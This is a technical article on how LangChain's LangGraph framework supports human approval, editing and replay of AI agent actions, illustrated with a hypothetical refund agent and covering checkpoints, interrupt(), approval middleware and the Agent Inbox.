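# Human-in-the-loop design in LangChain's LangGraph agent framework

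## Saving, editing and replaying an agent's work: the first designs of 2024

LangGraph is an open-source framework for building AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next action, usually in a loop. The software company LangChain released it in January 2024 and still maintains it. The company grew out of a Python package, also named langchain, that Harrison Chase first published in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, Chase (2025) recalls having no company or grand plan at the time. In November 2026, the company raised $300 million at a valuation of $3 billion (Dina, 2026, *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*).

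LangGraph appeals to businesses largely because it supports human-in-the-loop designs, in which a person approves, changes or answers something before an agent continues. It saves the agent's data after every step, so a person can stop the agent, correct the data, or send the agent back to an earlier step.

### A refund agent

LangChain's launch post, *LangGraph* (2024), justified a new library by the need for loops. The older package ran steps in sequence, but an agent has to repeat a cycle in which the model picks an action, the program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, until the model has a final answer. LangChain gave the example of a document search that returns nothing useful. A loop lets the model try a better query instead of continuing with the bad documents, as a chain would. But a simple loop leaves almost every decision to the model, and LangChain had found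 that teams putting agents into production often wanted more control, such as making a certain tool always run first. LangGraph therefore had developers lay out the loop as a graph.

Take a support agent at an online shop. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent's graph has four nodes, and each node is a function that does one step of the work:

- `read_request` takes in the message and looks up the order.
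- `propose_refund` hands both to a language model. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to run a function with stated arguments. Here it asks for a refund of 80 dollars.
- `pay_refund` sends the money.
- `send_email` has the model write to the customer, and sends the result.

Edges connect the nodes and determine which one runs next. The edge out of `propose_refund` is conditional. If the model's output is a request for a photo of the damage, the graph skips the payment and goes to `send_email` to send the request. The customer's reply starts the graph again at `read_request`. All the nodes read and update the same state, which holds the case's messages, order number and amount. The saved history of one customer's case is called a thread, and the program retrieves it by its thread ID.

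### Why the agent works in steps

A programmer could write the same agent as a single function with one big `while` loop, as Nuno Campos (2025) concedes in *Building LangGraph*, LangChain's own account of the design. This becomes a problem when a manager has to approve the 80 dollars but has gone home. A half-finished function exists only in the memory of one running process, which holds the line it has reached and the current value of every variable. Some functions can stop halfway, such as Python's generators, but Campos points out that a program can't save them in a portable form and resume them on a different machine a week later. The process therefore has to keep running until the manager answers, and if the server restarts, the agent's progress on the case is lost.

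Dividing the work into nodes avoids this problem. Between nodes, everything that matters is in the state, which is ordinary data that a program can write to a database. Any machine with the same code can read the state back and run the next node.

That still leaves the question of which node is next. By Campos's account LangGraph began with no real scheme for this, and an early precursor behaved unpredictably when nodes ran at the same time. The team settled on the method of Pregel, Google's system for computing over very large graphs. The state consists of named slots, or channels, and each channel has a version that goes up when its contents change. Nodes subscribe to channels. Edges work the same way underneath, since every node has a hidden channel that holds the condition of its incoming edges. LangGraph then repeats one cycle:

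1. It compares the current version of each channel with the version each subscribing node last saw, and selects the nodes that have something new to read.
2. It runs those nodes in parallel, each on its own copy of the state.
3. Once they have all finished, it applies their updates to the shared state in a fixed order and raises the version numbers.
4. It saves the result.

One round of this is called a "super-step". The run ends when no node has anything new to read or the run reaches the limit on rounds, which LangChain now sets at 10,007 by default.

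The copies and the fixed order matter when two nodes run at the same time. Suppose the shop adds a fraud check that runs alongside `propose_refund`, and both add a note to the case. The fraud check may finish first in one run and second in the next, but the notes are added in the same order both times. Campos wanted this to make debugging easier, since models already vary enough between runs that developers shouldn't have to suspect the framework too.

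### What a checkpoint holds, and what waiting costs

A checkpoint is the copy of the state that a component called the checkpointer saves at the end of a step. According to Campos, it contains the value and version of each channel and a record of which versions each node has most recently seen. The record is needed because a fresh machine with only the values could read that the refund is 80 dollars but would have no general way to determine whether `pay_refund` had already run.

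LangChain's *Checkpointers* gives the example of a graph with two nodes in a row, which produces exactly four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each node. A straight run of the refund agent would produce six by the same count. Each checkpoint also records its time, a link to its parent, and the names of the next nodes to run. An in-memory checkpointer is enough for experiments, but LangChain recommends a database such as Postgres for production.

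Campos describes a pause for a person as an "expected interruption", which LangGraph handles with the same machinery it uses to recover from a crash. While an agent waits for a manager, it has no running process and exists only as rows in a database, so storage is the only running cost. Other systems usually leave the agent running while it waits for an answer. That works for a few agents over a few minutes, but not for thousands waiting for days or months, because each one ties up a live process.

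By default, each checkpoint contains the full value of every channel, so a long conversation is saved to the database again at every step. According to LangChain's *Changelog*, version 1.2.0 of May 2026 added a type of channel, still in beta, that stores only what changed. Code changes can also cause problems for a waiting agent, because a resumed run combines the old saved state with the graph as currently compiled. Developers can safely add nodes, but if they rename `pay_refund` while a thread is paused before it, the run fails on resumption because LangGraph looks up the next node by name. If they rename the `amount` key in the state, the saved amount is lost.

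The developer also chooses when LangGraph writes checkpoints to the database. The fastest setting, `exit`, writes only when a run finishes, fails or stops for a person, so a finished run presumably has no intermediate checkpoints to go back to. The safest setting, `sync`, makes the Python version write each checkpoint before the next step starts. In the JavaScript version, according to LangChain, later steps can go ahead under `sync` before the write completes, and a crash can lose recent checkpoints. This hardly matters for an agent that answers questions, but an agent that sends money could make a payment and then crash before any record of it reaches the database.

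Software for running long jobs in steps existed well before LangGraph, and Campos explains why LangChain didn't use it. Apache Airflow and similar tools arrange work as a directed acyclic graph, in which no path leads back to an earlier point, but agents need to loop. Durable execution engines such as Temporal came closer, but they predate language-model agents and lacked a way to stream output to the user as it appears. They also added a delay between steps that chatbot developers would notice, and they slowed down as a job's history grew. This is a vendor's case for its own product. The argument about loops doesn't depend on timings, but the claims about Temporal's speed do, and Campos gives none. The slowdown from a growing history matters most for paused agents. LangGraph loads only the latest checkpoint when it resumes, so restarting an agent at its five-hundredth step takes about as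 much work as restarting it at its fifth, provided the state itself hasn't grown much larger.

### Interrupt and Authorize, February 2024

LangGraph's January launch post gave human involvement little attention. It linked to sample code that added a human step before tool calls, and it listed "more controlled human-in-the-loop workflows" as future work. Three weeks later, LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop with OpenGPTs and LangGraph* (2024) introduced two controls in OpenGPTs, an open-source application for creating custom chatbots. LangChain argued that human supervision, approval or editing could be "the difference between a toy and a deployment useful in the real world".

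The first control, Interrupt, lets the user stop the agent by hand while watching its output appear. LangGraph keeps the state as of the last complete step. The user can then resume the agent or send a new message, which cancels the pending steps. The agent stays stopped until the user does one of these.

When the user turns on Authorize, the agent stops before every tool call. The user can resume to accept the call, or send a message to redirect the agent, in which case the tool doesn't run. Again, the user can also leave the agent paused.

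Interrupt works only if someone is watching the agent and reacts quickly. It also saves the state as of the last complete step, which can leave out an action already under way. Suppose the user presses the button while `pay_refund` is waiting for the bank to reply. The last complete step is then `propose_refund`, so the saved state contains no record of a payment, though the bank may well have sent the money. On resumption, `pay_refund` starts again from its first line and could pay the refund twice. The same problem can arise in any node, because LangGraph saves between nodes and never partway through one. LangChain now advises developers to write nodes that can safely run twice. For example, a payment node might attach a unique key to each refund so that the bank ignores a duplicate.

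Authorize avoids that race because it stops the agent before the tool starts, but it stops for a harmless order lookup as readily as for a payment. Although the post discusses editing, neither control let the user edit the proposed action directly. A manager who thinks the lamp is worth 60 dollars can't change the 80, and instead has to type something like "make it 60" and see what the model proposes next.

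### Breakpoints and edits

A breakpoint addresses the first complaint by pausing the graph before or after a named node. The developer sets breakpoints when compiling the graph, by listing the nodes under `interrupt_before` or `interrupt_after`. With a breakpoint before `pay_refund`, the order lookup runs unattended and the graph pauses before the payment.

To continue, the program calls the graph again with the same thread ID and `None` as the input. LangChain now explains that reusing the thread ID is not enough to resume a run. A new message on the same thread starts new work on top of the old state, and adding the ID of an earlier checkpoint replays from that point.

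LangChain's *How to Add Breakpoints*, a page of the older documentation, described stopping before a node as "the primary supported way" to get manual approval. LangChain now keeps breakpoints for debugging and recommends against them for human review. It recommends `interrupt()` instead, a function added in December 2024 that pauses a graph from inside a node. One drawback of a fixed breakpoint is that it stops the refund agent whatever the amount, so even a 5-dollar refund has to wait for the manager.

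Editing the state deals with the second complaint. While the agent is paused at the breakpoint, `get_state` returns the saved state, including the proposed 80 dollars, and `update_state` can change it. The manager's screen sets `amount` to 60 without another exchange with the model, the program resumes the graph, and the customer gets 60 dollars. LangChain's early documentation listed two purposes for the feature: giving users better control over an agent's actions, and rewinding a graph to reproduce or avoid a problem.

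LangGraph applies an edit by the same rules as an update from a node. An edit to a plain value such as `amount` replaces it. If the channel has a reducer, a rule for combining old and new values, the edit may add the new value to the old one instead. For example, if the conversation is stored in a list that only appends, a corrected message is added after the wrong one, and the model receives both. LangChain supplies a reducer for messages that replaces an old message with a new one that has the same ID.

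### Going back to an earlier step

LangGraph normally saves a checkpoint at each step, so a person who missed the moment to step in can return to it. LangChain calls this time travel. A replay runs the graph again from an earlier checkpoint with the saved state, while a fork changes that state first.

Calling `update_state` on an old checkpoint adds a new checkpoint that branches off from it, according to LangChain's *Use time-travel*. The original history stays intact, although the name "time travel" might suggest that the thread is rolled back. LangChain notes that in its server version, even a replay without edits creates a new branch. A thread that people have revisited a few times is therefore a tree, and the list of its checkpoints, newest first, can mix several branches. Developers have to follow the parent links to tell which checkpoint came from which.

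Nodes before the chosen checkpoint don't run again, because their results are already in the saved state. Nodes after it do, and LangGraph repeats their model calls and requests to other systems, so the results can differ. If someone replays the lamp case from before `propose_refund`, the model might propose 75 dollars this time, or ask for the photo. Replay is therefore an unreliable way to find out why the agent acted as it did the first time, and it's better to read the original checkpoints for that.

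A replay or fork also repeats any `interrupt()` pause after its starting point, and the pause needs a new answer. In LangChain's example, a node prompts for a name and receives "Alice"; a fork from before that node prompts again and receives "Bob". If two questions are in separate nodes, a fork from between them keeps the first answer and repeats only the second question. This is surely the right behaviour for approvals, since a manager who approved 80 dollars has not approved a different sum. The changelog entry for version 1.1.0, of March 2026, reports a fix so that replays "no longer reuse stale" answers. Before then, a replay could apparently take an old approval as the reply to a new question. The entry is a single line and does not indicate how many graphs the fault affected.

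Replay is also limited when one graph runs inside another. If `pay_refund` were a graph with a fraud check followed by a transfer, LangGraph would by default treat it as one step of the larger graph. Nobody could go back to the point between the check and the transfer. The inner graph would run again from its start, and any questions for a person would appear again. A developer can give the inner graph its own checkpoint history with one setting, but has to do so beforehand.

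Now suppose that the refund agent had no breakpoint, paid 80 dollars, and emailed the customer. The next morning the manager sees that the right figure was 60 and decides to go back and fix it. The code is short:

```python
history = graph.get_state_history(config)
before_pay = next(s for s in history if s.next == ("pay_refund",))
fork = graph.update_state(before_pay.config, {"amount": 60})
graph.invoke(None, fork)
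```

It finds the checkpoint at which `pay_refund` was due to run, branches from it with the new amount, and lets the graph continue. The checkpoints of the thread, set beside the shop's bank account, then look like this:

| Checkpoint | Comes after | Amount in the state | Next node | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing yet | none | start | 0 |
| 2 | the customer's message | none | `read_request` | 0 |
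| 3 | `read_request` | none | `propose_refund` | 0 |
| 4 | `propose_refund` | 80 | `pay_refund` | 0 |
| 5 | `pay_refund` | 80 | `send_email` | 80 |
| 6 | `send_email` | 80 | none | 80 |
| 7, branching from 4 | the manager's edit | 60 | `pay_refund` | 80 |
| 8 | `pay_refund` | 60 | `send_email` | 140 |
| 9 | `send_email` | 60 | none | 140 |

The customer should have received 60 dollars but now has 140, along with two conflicting emails. The 140 total appears nowhere in the agent's state. The old branch ends with a refund of 80 and the new one with a refund of 60, and each correctly records its own run. Someone who opened only the latest checkpoint would conclude that the correction had worked.

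Replay rewinds the agent's record but doesn't undo a bank transfer. LangChain warns that running a checkpoint again "does not reverse earlier external effects", such as sent messages or database writes. It advises developers to check those effects first and ask the user to confirm before starting a new branch. That is sound advice, but it relies on the developer to build the check into the interface and on the user to take it seriously. A payment key tied to the order would help somewhat, because the bank would refuse the second transfer and the shop would lose 20 dollars instead of 80. But a carelessly written node might still record the 60 dollars as paid.

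`update_state` has an optional argument, `as_node`, that handles this case better. It makes an edit count as the output of a chosen node, and the graph resumes with whatever follows that node. Suppose the manager first recovers the 20 dollars from the customer by hand. The manager can then fork from checkpoint 4 with the amount set to 60 and `as_node` set to `pay_refund`. The graph goes straight to `send_email`, so no more money leaves the account. A person still has to recover the 20 dollars, unless the developer has written another node to do it.

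## Pausing an agent for a person's decision: interrupt() and tool approval, December 2024 to 2026

A breakpoint stops the refund agent at the same node every time, and the manager can reply only by editing the state. LangGraph also had `NodeInterrupt`, an exception that a node could raise to pause itself, but the manager still had to edit the state separately to reply. In December 2024 LangChain added `interrupt()`, which handles both the pause and the reply.

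LangChain's *Making it easier to build human-in-the-loop agents with interrupt* (2024) explains that `interrupt()` was modeled on Python's `input()`. The line `answer = input("Refund 80 dollars?")` prints the question in a terminal and returns whatever the person types. Programmers find this easy to write and read, but it blocks the whole program until somebody at the terminal answers. The line `answer = interrupt("Refund 80 dollars?")` looks almost the same, but LangGraph saves the question along with the state, so no process has to wait for the answer.

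### One pause, step by step

Suppose the shop adds a node, `approve_refund`, between `propose_refund` and `pay_refund`:

```python
def approve_refund(state):
    if state["amount"] <= 20:
        return {"approved": True}
    answer = interrupt({"question": "Pay this refund?", "amount": state["amount"]})
    return {"approved": answer["approved"], "amount": answer["amount"]}

config = {"configurable": {"thread_id": "lamp-case"}}
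graph.invoke({"messages": [complaint]}, config)
graph.invoke(Command(resume={"approved": True, "amount": 60}), config)
```

The `if` at the top does what a breakpoint couldn't: a 5-dollar refund goes straight through. For the lamp, the following happens:

1. The node reaches `interrupt()`, which raises a special exception. The exception travels up to LangGraph's runtime, the code that runs the graph.
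2. The runtime saves the state through the checkpointer, marks the thread as interrupted and stores the question.
3. The first `graph.invoke` returns, with the question under the key `__interrupt__`. The shop's software shows it to the manager.
4. The graph waits. There is no time limit.
5. The manager changes 80 to 60 and approves. The software calls the graph again with `Command(resume=...)` and the same thread ID. A different ID would start an empty thread.
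6. LangGraph runs `approve_refund` again. This time `interrupt()` returns the manager's answer instead of raising the exception, and the node finishes.

A conditional edge then leads to `pay_refund`, or to `send_email` if the manager refused.

`interrupt()` pauses the graph by raising an exception. If a developer puts the call inside a `try` block that catches every exception, this one never reaches the runtime, and the graph doesn't pause. Whether the customer then gets 80 dollars without approval depends on the code in the `except` block. LangChain advises catching only specific types of exception around the call.

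### The node starts again from its first line

`input()` continues from the line where it stopped, but `interrupt()` can't. Since LangGraph saves only between nodes, it runs the whole node again on resumption. Suppose the developer wants a support ticket for every refund that needs approval:

```python
def approve_refund(state):
    ticket = create_ticket(state["order_number"])
    answer = interrupt({"ticket": ticket, "amount": state["amount"]})
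    return {"ticket": ticket, "approved": answer["approved"]}
```

On Monday the node creates ticket 501 and pauses. On Tuesday the manager approves, the node restarts, and it creates ticket 502 before `interrupt()` returns the answer. The agent's state now holds only 502, because Monday's run never reached its `return` line. Ticket 501, the one the manager saw, stays open. A second `interrupt()` in the same node would lead to a third ticket.

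A model call in the same position could do more damage. If a single node called the model for an amount and then paused for the manager's approval, the manager could approve 80 dollars, the model could return 95 when the node ran again, and the agent would pay 95. The refund agent avoids this only because `propose_refund` is a separate node, whose result LangGraph has already saved.

LangChain disclosed the restart in its announcement, but it still surprises people. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a question on LangChain's forum, a developer reports duplicate log lines after every resumption. The developer's team also had work that was meant to run exactly once before a person checked it. They could ensure this by splitting each node in two, but that felt like "ceremony forced by the runtime". They rejected using an internal flag that shows whether a node is resuming, because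 it also turns on when LangGraph retries a failed node.

There are three remedies, and LangChain recommends all of them:

- The developer can make the operation idempotent, so that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Here `create_ticket` would first look for an open ticket on that order.
- The developer can move the effect below `interrupt()`. This is no use if the ticket is how the manager learns of the case. It's also not a complete cure, since a node that creates the ticket and then crashes before finishing will create another when LangGraph retries it.
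- The developer can put the effect in its own node, `open_ticket`, ahead of the pause. LangGraph saves the ticket number when that node finishes and doesn't run it again on resumption.

The separate node is probably the best default, even if it adds extra code. The only remaining risk is a crash inside `open_ticket` itself, and checking for an existing ticket handles that.

### Several questions in one node

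LangGraph matches answers to questions by order because the runtime restarts the node without a saved position in the code. When a node calls `interrupt()` twice, the runtime keeps a list of the answers so far. On each run, the first call takes the first answer in the list and the second call takes the second. This works as long as the node makes the same calls in the same order every time.

Suppose the node's questions change when it reruns. The node looks up the lamp's warranty, asks "Is this damage covered?" if the result is unclear, and then asks "Pay 80 dollars?" On the first run the result is unclear, and the manager answers yes to the first question. On the rerun the warranty system returns a clear result, so the code skips that question. The payment question is now the first `interrupt()` in the node, so it receives the manager's earlier yes, and the agent pays the 80 dollars without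 approval.

LangChain therefore tells developers not to conditionally skip an `interrupt()` in a node that has several. The amount check in the first sketch is harmless because the node has only one `interrupt()` and the amount comes from saved state, which doesn't change between the two runs.

Loops cause a milder form of this problem. If a developer puts `interrupt()` inside a `while True` loop to repeat the question until the manager types a valid number, each new answer makes the node replay all the earlier attempts. LangChain recommends asking once per run of the node, saving the error message in the state, and using a conditional edge to return to the node.

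When several nodes pause in parallel, the program can't rely on order to match answers to questions, so it sends back a mapping from each interrupt's ID to its answer. Version 1.2.20 of LangGraph, released on November 5, 2026, gave every `interrupt()` call within a node its own ID as well, according to Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026). It also added a strict mode that rejects stale answers, which should help when a manager clicks "approve" in a browser tab left open since an earlier question. In its documentation from December, LangChain still warns that answers within a node are matched strictly by position, so the IDs haven't made it safe to reorder questions.

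### What can change during the wait

An agent that can wait for months will sometimes resume after the facts have changed. While the lamp case waits for the manager, the customer may get the money back through the card company, or the shop may change its refund policy. The saved state would still show an unpaid 80-dollar claim. LangChain advises rereading such facts after a long pause, just before the action that depends on them.

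This conflicts with the advice on duplicates. A step in an earlier node runs only once, which is right for creating a ticket, but the check for whether the bank has already paid should run again. So `pay_refund` needs its own check.

Permission can also lapse before the agent acts. A manager might approve a refund and then withdraw the approval or leave the company. LangChain advises confirming that permission still holds before taking the action. If withdrawing approval has to take effect immediately, the system that carries out the action (here, the payment system) should make this check.

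### Typed answers

For more than a year after its release, `interrupt()` accepted any answer in JSON, a standard text format for data. If the manager's screen sent "sixty" instead of 60, the node received "sixty", and the developer had to catch the error. Since version 1.2.12, released in 2026, a developer can pass `interrupt()` a `response_schema` that describes the expected answer, such as a yes or no called `approved` and a number called `amount`. LangGraph rejects an answer that doesn't fit the schema, and the program can send a corrected one on the same thread. LangChain's Studio tool also uses the schema to show the reviewer a form with a switch and a number field instead of a box of raw JSON.

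LangGraph checks the answer against the schema only if the developer writes the schema as a Python type. If the developer supplies a plain JSON Schema dictionary, LangGraph passes it on for display and accepts any answer. Even with a Python type, a person who means to enter 80 can enter 800 by mistake unless the developer also sets a limit.

### A policy for each tool

In the refund graph, the developer decides where the payment step goes. In many agents, the model instead picks from a set of tools on each turn, so there is no obvious place for an approval node. Developers can put `interrupt()` inside the tool itself, and in 2025 LangChain's documentation offered sample code for a wrapper that added a pause to any tool. The 1.x versions of the langchain package, which LangChain began releasing in October 2025, include a ready-made version as middleware, code that runs around an agent's model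 and tool calls.

The developer gives the middleware a policy. Suppose the shop rebuilds its agent this way, with `pay_refund` and `send_email` as tools:

```python
HumanInTheLoopMiddleware(
    interrupt_on={
        "pay_refund": {
            "allowed_decisions": ["approve", "edit", "reject"],
            "when": lambda request: request.tool_call["args"]["amount"] > 20,
        },
        "send_email": True,
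        "look_up_order": False,
    },
)
```

`True` pauses every call to the tool and gives the reviewer all the options. `False` lets the tool run without review. A tool that isn't in the list also runs without review, according to LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, so if a colleague later gives the agent a tool for issuing store credit and forgets to add it to the list, the agent can issue credit with nobody checking.

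LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* defines four decisions. For a proposed refund of 80 dollars, they would work like this:

| Decision | What happens | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| `approve` | `pay_refund` runs with 80 dollars | The tool's result |
| `edit` | `pay_refund` runs with the manager's 60 dollars | A note that a reviewer replaced the call, then the tool's result |
| `reject` | `pay_refund` doesn't run | An error, with the manager's reason |
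| `respond` | `pay_refund` doesn't run | The manager's text, as a successful result |

`respond` exists for tools that stand in for a person. A model might call a tool named `ask_user` to find out which colour of lamp the customer wants, and the person's reply becomes the tool's whole output. `respond` is unsuitable for refusing a call. If the manager answers a `pay_refund` call with "No, that's too much" under `respond`, the model receives those words as the output of a successful payment and might well email the customer that the money is on its way. The word once covered refusals, since LangChain's notes on a code change from about September 2025 list renaming `respond` to `reject` as a to-do. The sketch above leaves `respond` out of the options for `pay_refund`, which seems wise for any tool that has real effects.

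After a person edits a call, the model's own message still contains the original call for 80 dollars, so the conversation doesn't match what the shop carried out. The note in the table marks the change as intentional and includes an instruction not to repeat the original call. LangChain still advises keeping edits small, because a large one may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool again.

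Rejection also relies on the model. By default, the middleware instructs the model not to retry a rejected call unless the user asks. If the model retried a refund of 80 dollars, the call would pause again. But if it split the refund into four calls of 20 dollars, they would all pass the policy above because the condition checks each call separately.

### Conditions that change

The `when` condition is the middleware's counterpart to the `if` in `approve_refund`, and it has a worse version of the restart problem. The middleware evaluates the condition again when the agent resumes. If the result has changed from true to false, the middleware ignores the reviewer's answer and runs the tool, even if the answer was `reject`.

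A fixed limit of 20 dollars can't change between the two evaluations, but a daily total can. Suppose the shop reviews refunds only once the day's total has passed 1,000 dollars. The agent proposes a refund at 11 p.m. and pauses. When the manager rejects it at 8 the next morning, the new day's total is still close to zero, so the condition is false and the agent pays the refund despite the rejection. Conditions should therefore depend only on the call's arguments, or on something else that stays fixed during the wait.

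Fixed conditions can be crude, and LangChain has started to let developers have a model assess tool calls instead. In November 2026 it added beta middleware to its JavaScript package that blocks calls the model classifies as risky, without asking a person to decide. The Python package has the same feature.

### One pause per turn or one per call

A model can request several tool calls in one turn. At first, the middleware could handle these only as a batch, in which one `interrupt()` lists every call that needs review and the program sends back a list of decisions in the same order. In the autumn of 2026, LangChain added a second mode, `per_call`, in which each call pauses separately and has its own ID. This mode became available in the JavaScript package on October 15. The batch is still the default, but LangChain recommends `per_call` for new agents and plans to make it the default in the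 next major release.

The release notes and documentation point to several problems that this solves. The most serious is probably that a decision can be applied to the wrong tool call. Suppose the model proposes refunds of 80, 45 and 120 dollars in one turn. The manager's screen sorts them from smallest to largest, the manager rejects the 45 and approves the others, and the software returns the decisions in that sorted order. The rejection is then applied to the 80-dollar refund, and the agent pays the 45 that the manager refused. An ID on each decision matches it to the right refund regardless of order.

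Batching decisions also delays tool calls. According to LangChain's 2025 notes, no tool in the turn could run until every decision was in, even if it needed no approval, so a long search would have to wait until the manager had decided on every refund. In `per_call` mode, the search starts at once, and each refund goes out when its own decision arrives. The model still can't take its next turn until all the calls have finished.

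The third improvement is that `per_call` limits and checks a reviewer's edits. In a batch, an edit supplies the tool's name as well as its arguments, so a reviewer's software could turn a refund into a call to a different tool. A `per_call` edit must keep the same tool, and LangGraph normally checks the new arguments against that tool's definition before saving the answer. If the manager's edit leaves out the amount, the program gets an error naming the missing field and can try again.

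The new mode, however, can run tools twice. If the software sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the others may run while their questions still appear as pending. Answering those questions again runs the tools again. The customer with three broken items could then get two refunds of 120 dollars. LangChain advises checking answers against the schema first or sending them one at a time. Sending them one at a time is surely worth the extra work when payments are involved.

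The restart hazard also applies here. When the agent resumes, any middleware listed before the approval step runs again up to the pause, so anything it does before then must be safe to repeat. Middleware that retries failed tools has to come after the approval step, or the manager will have to answer the same question again at each retry.

### When a ticket queue is simpler

These mechanisms are for agents that continue after the decision. In *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph*, Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) describe a case where they think the mechanisms are justified. A manager asks whether the company can dismiss an employee immediately for expense fraud. The graph drafts an answer, rates the risk as high, and pauses to show a reviewer the draft and the relevant policy passages. Once the reviewer replies, the graph applies the feedback and records the decision. The draft,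 the passages and the risk rating must all be kept during the wait, so a checkpoint stores them together.

Pearson and colleagues argue that if approval happens outside the system and nothing resumes inside the graph, an ordinary queue or ticket system is usually simpler. This is design advice, not based on measurements, but it's hard to disagree with. If the shop's accounts team pays refunds through its own software, the agent can file a ticket that reads "80 dollars, broken lamp, photo attached" and stop. Nobody then has to think about restarts, stale answers or the order of questions.

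Some companies need approval to happen in an existing system and the agent to continue afterwards. For these, LangChain suggests using one node to submit the request to the approval system and save its ID, and a separate node to pause. The answer that resumes the graph then means only that somebody has returned to the case, so the agent looks up the request's actual status and pauses again if the decision is still pending. If the manager wants 60 dollars instead of 80, the agent submits a new request, so that the approval system always holds the amount somebody approved.

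## Ambient agents, the agent inbox and LangChain's case for human involvement, 2025

`interrupt()` and the approval middleware let an agent wait for an answer, but the developer still has to decide when the agent should ask a person, and that person has to find out that it has asked. Harrison Chase took up both problems in January 2025. *Introducing ambient agents* (Chase, 2025) proposed agents that run in the background, respond to events, and ask for attention only when they need it.

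### Agents that respond to events

An ambient agent listens to a stream of events, such as incoming emails, and can act on many of them at once. A chatbot waits for somebody to send it a message, and its user can usually hold only one conversation at a time. The shop's refund agent would be ambient if every complaint sent to the support address started its own thread, without an employee opening a chat window.

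The agent can also take longer, since nobody is waiting for the reply. Chase made this point in a May 2025 talk at a conference held by Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm. In the recording, Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, he says a chatbot can call perhaps one or two tools before its user loses patience, while a background agent can call many and add steps for planning or checking its work. By his definition, coding agents such as Claude Code aren't ambient even if they run for hours, because a person starts each job.

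Chase stressed that "ambient does not mean fully autonomous". At Sequoia, he gave the example of an agent that gives refunds to customers who email in, and said a company would definitely want a person to approve some of the refunds at the start. He also had a commercial reason for avoiding the word "autonomous". In *3 ingredients for building reliable enterprise agents*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Chase (2025) said that people who hear the word assume mistakes will have serious consequences, because they won't be able to oversee the agent.

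### Notify, question and review

Chase had been using an email assistant of his own for months, and he used it to illustrate three ways an agent can involve a person:

- **Notify.** The assistant flags an email and does nothing else. It can't sign a contract that arrives through DocuSign, but Chase should know that the contract is there.
- **Question.** The assistant asks for something it doesn't know. If an invitation to a conference arrives and nothing in its instructions covers conferences, it asks Chase whether he wants to go, and then writes the reply.
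- **Review.** The assistant drafts an email and waits. Chase can approve the draft, edit the text, or tell the assistant what to change.

The agent asks a question only if the model recognizes that it lacks information, but review can be hard-coded, as Chase suggests developers do for actions that are "dangerous" enough. If the model wrongly assumes that Chase loves conferences, the agent won't ask him about the invitation, but it will still need his approval to send the acceptance email.

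LangChain released its email assistant as open-source code and as a free hosted prototype for Google accounts. According to LangChain's setup guide, *AI Email Assistant*, the hosted version first sorts each email into "ignore", "notify" or "respond". It marks "ignore" emails as read and drafts replies only to "respond" emails. The user has to approve every outgoing email and calendar event.

An approval step lets a person stop a bad email, but nobody reviews the assistant's decision to ignore a message. If the assistant puts a customer's complaint under "ignore", it proposes no action, so there is nothing to approve, and the complaint sits in the mailbox looking as if somebody has read it. Chase joked in his announcement that if he had ignored anyone, it was definitely the agent's fault.

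### From Slack to an inbox, and partly back

In August 2024, *UX for Agents, Part 2* (Chase, 2024) described an earlier version of the assistant. That version sent Chase its questions through the workplace messaging service Slack, and he answered in a thread. Slack was convenient because LangChain's staff already had it open all day. But after a few notifications went unanswered, a backlog built up and people lost track of it. Slack worked well for sending an agent a message but less well for anything else.

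LangChain replaced it with Agent Inbox, a separate web interface modeled partly on an email inbox and partly on a customer support ticketing system. The inbox lists the questions and proposed actions awaiting a person, which at launch were sorted by time. Opening an item shows a fuller description of what the agent wants to do. According to the conference's write-up of Chase's enterprise talk, the open-source version lets the person choose accept, edit, response (a written reply) or ignore. Chase was already using the name in 2024, when he said it was really an inbox for people to help agents, which he called "a bit of a chilling thought".

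In the first version of the inbox, a user answered an agent's question and then had to wait for the agent to return with another. In Sequoia Capital's January 2026 interview *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, Chase says he found this tiresome when he wanted to make several small changes to one email. LangChain changed the inbox so that opening it brings the user into a chat with the agent, which he called "a big unlock". He doubted that a purely asynchronous mode works yet. A year earlier he had offered ambient agents as a way to avoid opening chat windows, but he found that people still needed one to correct an agent's work.

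In late 2026, the inbox survives mainly as part of a commercial product, LangSmith Fleet. LangChain previewed this tool for creating agents without programming in October 2025 under the name Agent Builder, and renamed it in March 2026. LangChain's *Introducing LangSmith Fleet* (2026) presents the inbox as one place to review the actions of all of a company's agents. Fleet was still on the product menu of LangChain's blog post *The Agent Lake* on November 24, 2026, and its documentation from that month describes an inbox. The future of the free version is less clear. LangChain's GitHub page shows a code update on March 21, 2026, two days after the Fleet announcement, but the company has put its newer approval features into Fleet.

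In Fleet, a user sets each tool to Auto, which runs it without approval, or Ask, which makes the agent pause first. LangChain says a reviewer can then accept the action, or reject it and tell the agent what to change. Another documentation page, *Access & oversight*, also mentions editing. Who can review an action depends on whose accounts the agent uses. If the agent has one fixed set of credentials for everyone, only people with permission to edit the agent can review its actions. If it acts through each user's own accounts, each user reviews their own actions. The refund agent would presumably have fixed credentials, so an employee who can run it but not edit it couldn't approve a refund.

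LangChain has also returned to using Slack for human review. According to its *LangSmith Fleet changelog*, Fleet agents began posting a notice in the original Slack thread in June 2026 when they paused for a person. The documentation now describes Approve and Deny buttons in the thread, so a user who starts an agent from Slack can decide without opening the inbox.

### Chase's reasons for keeping people involved

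The January post gives three reasons, and the Sequoia talk adds a fourth, that people's input improves results. Chase's example is deep research, where the agent asks the user several questions before it starts a long investigation. He says this produces much better reports than working from the first request alone. He cites no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. Unlike an approval at the end, which can only let the work through, change it or stop it, an answer at the start can improve the work.

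Chase's main reason for human review is that it lowers the stakes of putting an agent into production. A company would need immense trust in an agent before letting it update a database or email an important client unsupervised. If a person must approve each such action, he writes, "you can be sure that no errant email will get sent". The software can guarantee only that no email is sent without approval, so stopping an errant one depends on the person who reads the draft.

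Chase's third reason is trust. Colleagues ask each other questions and discuss ideas, and he expects people to adopt agents more readily if agents do the same. He points to Devin, a coding agent that people can talk to in Slack much as they would to a human developer. His explanation is sensible, but a familiar manner would also make people more likely to accept a bad agent.

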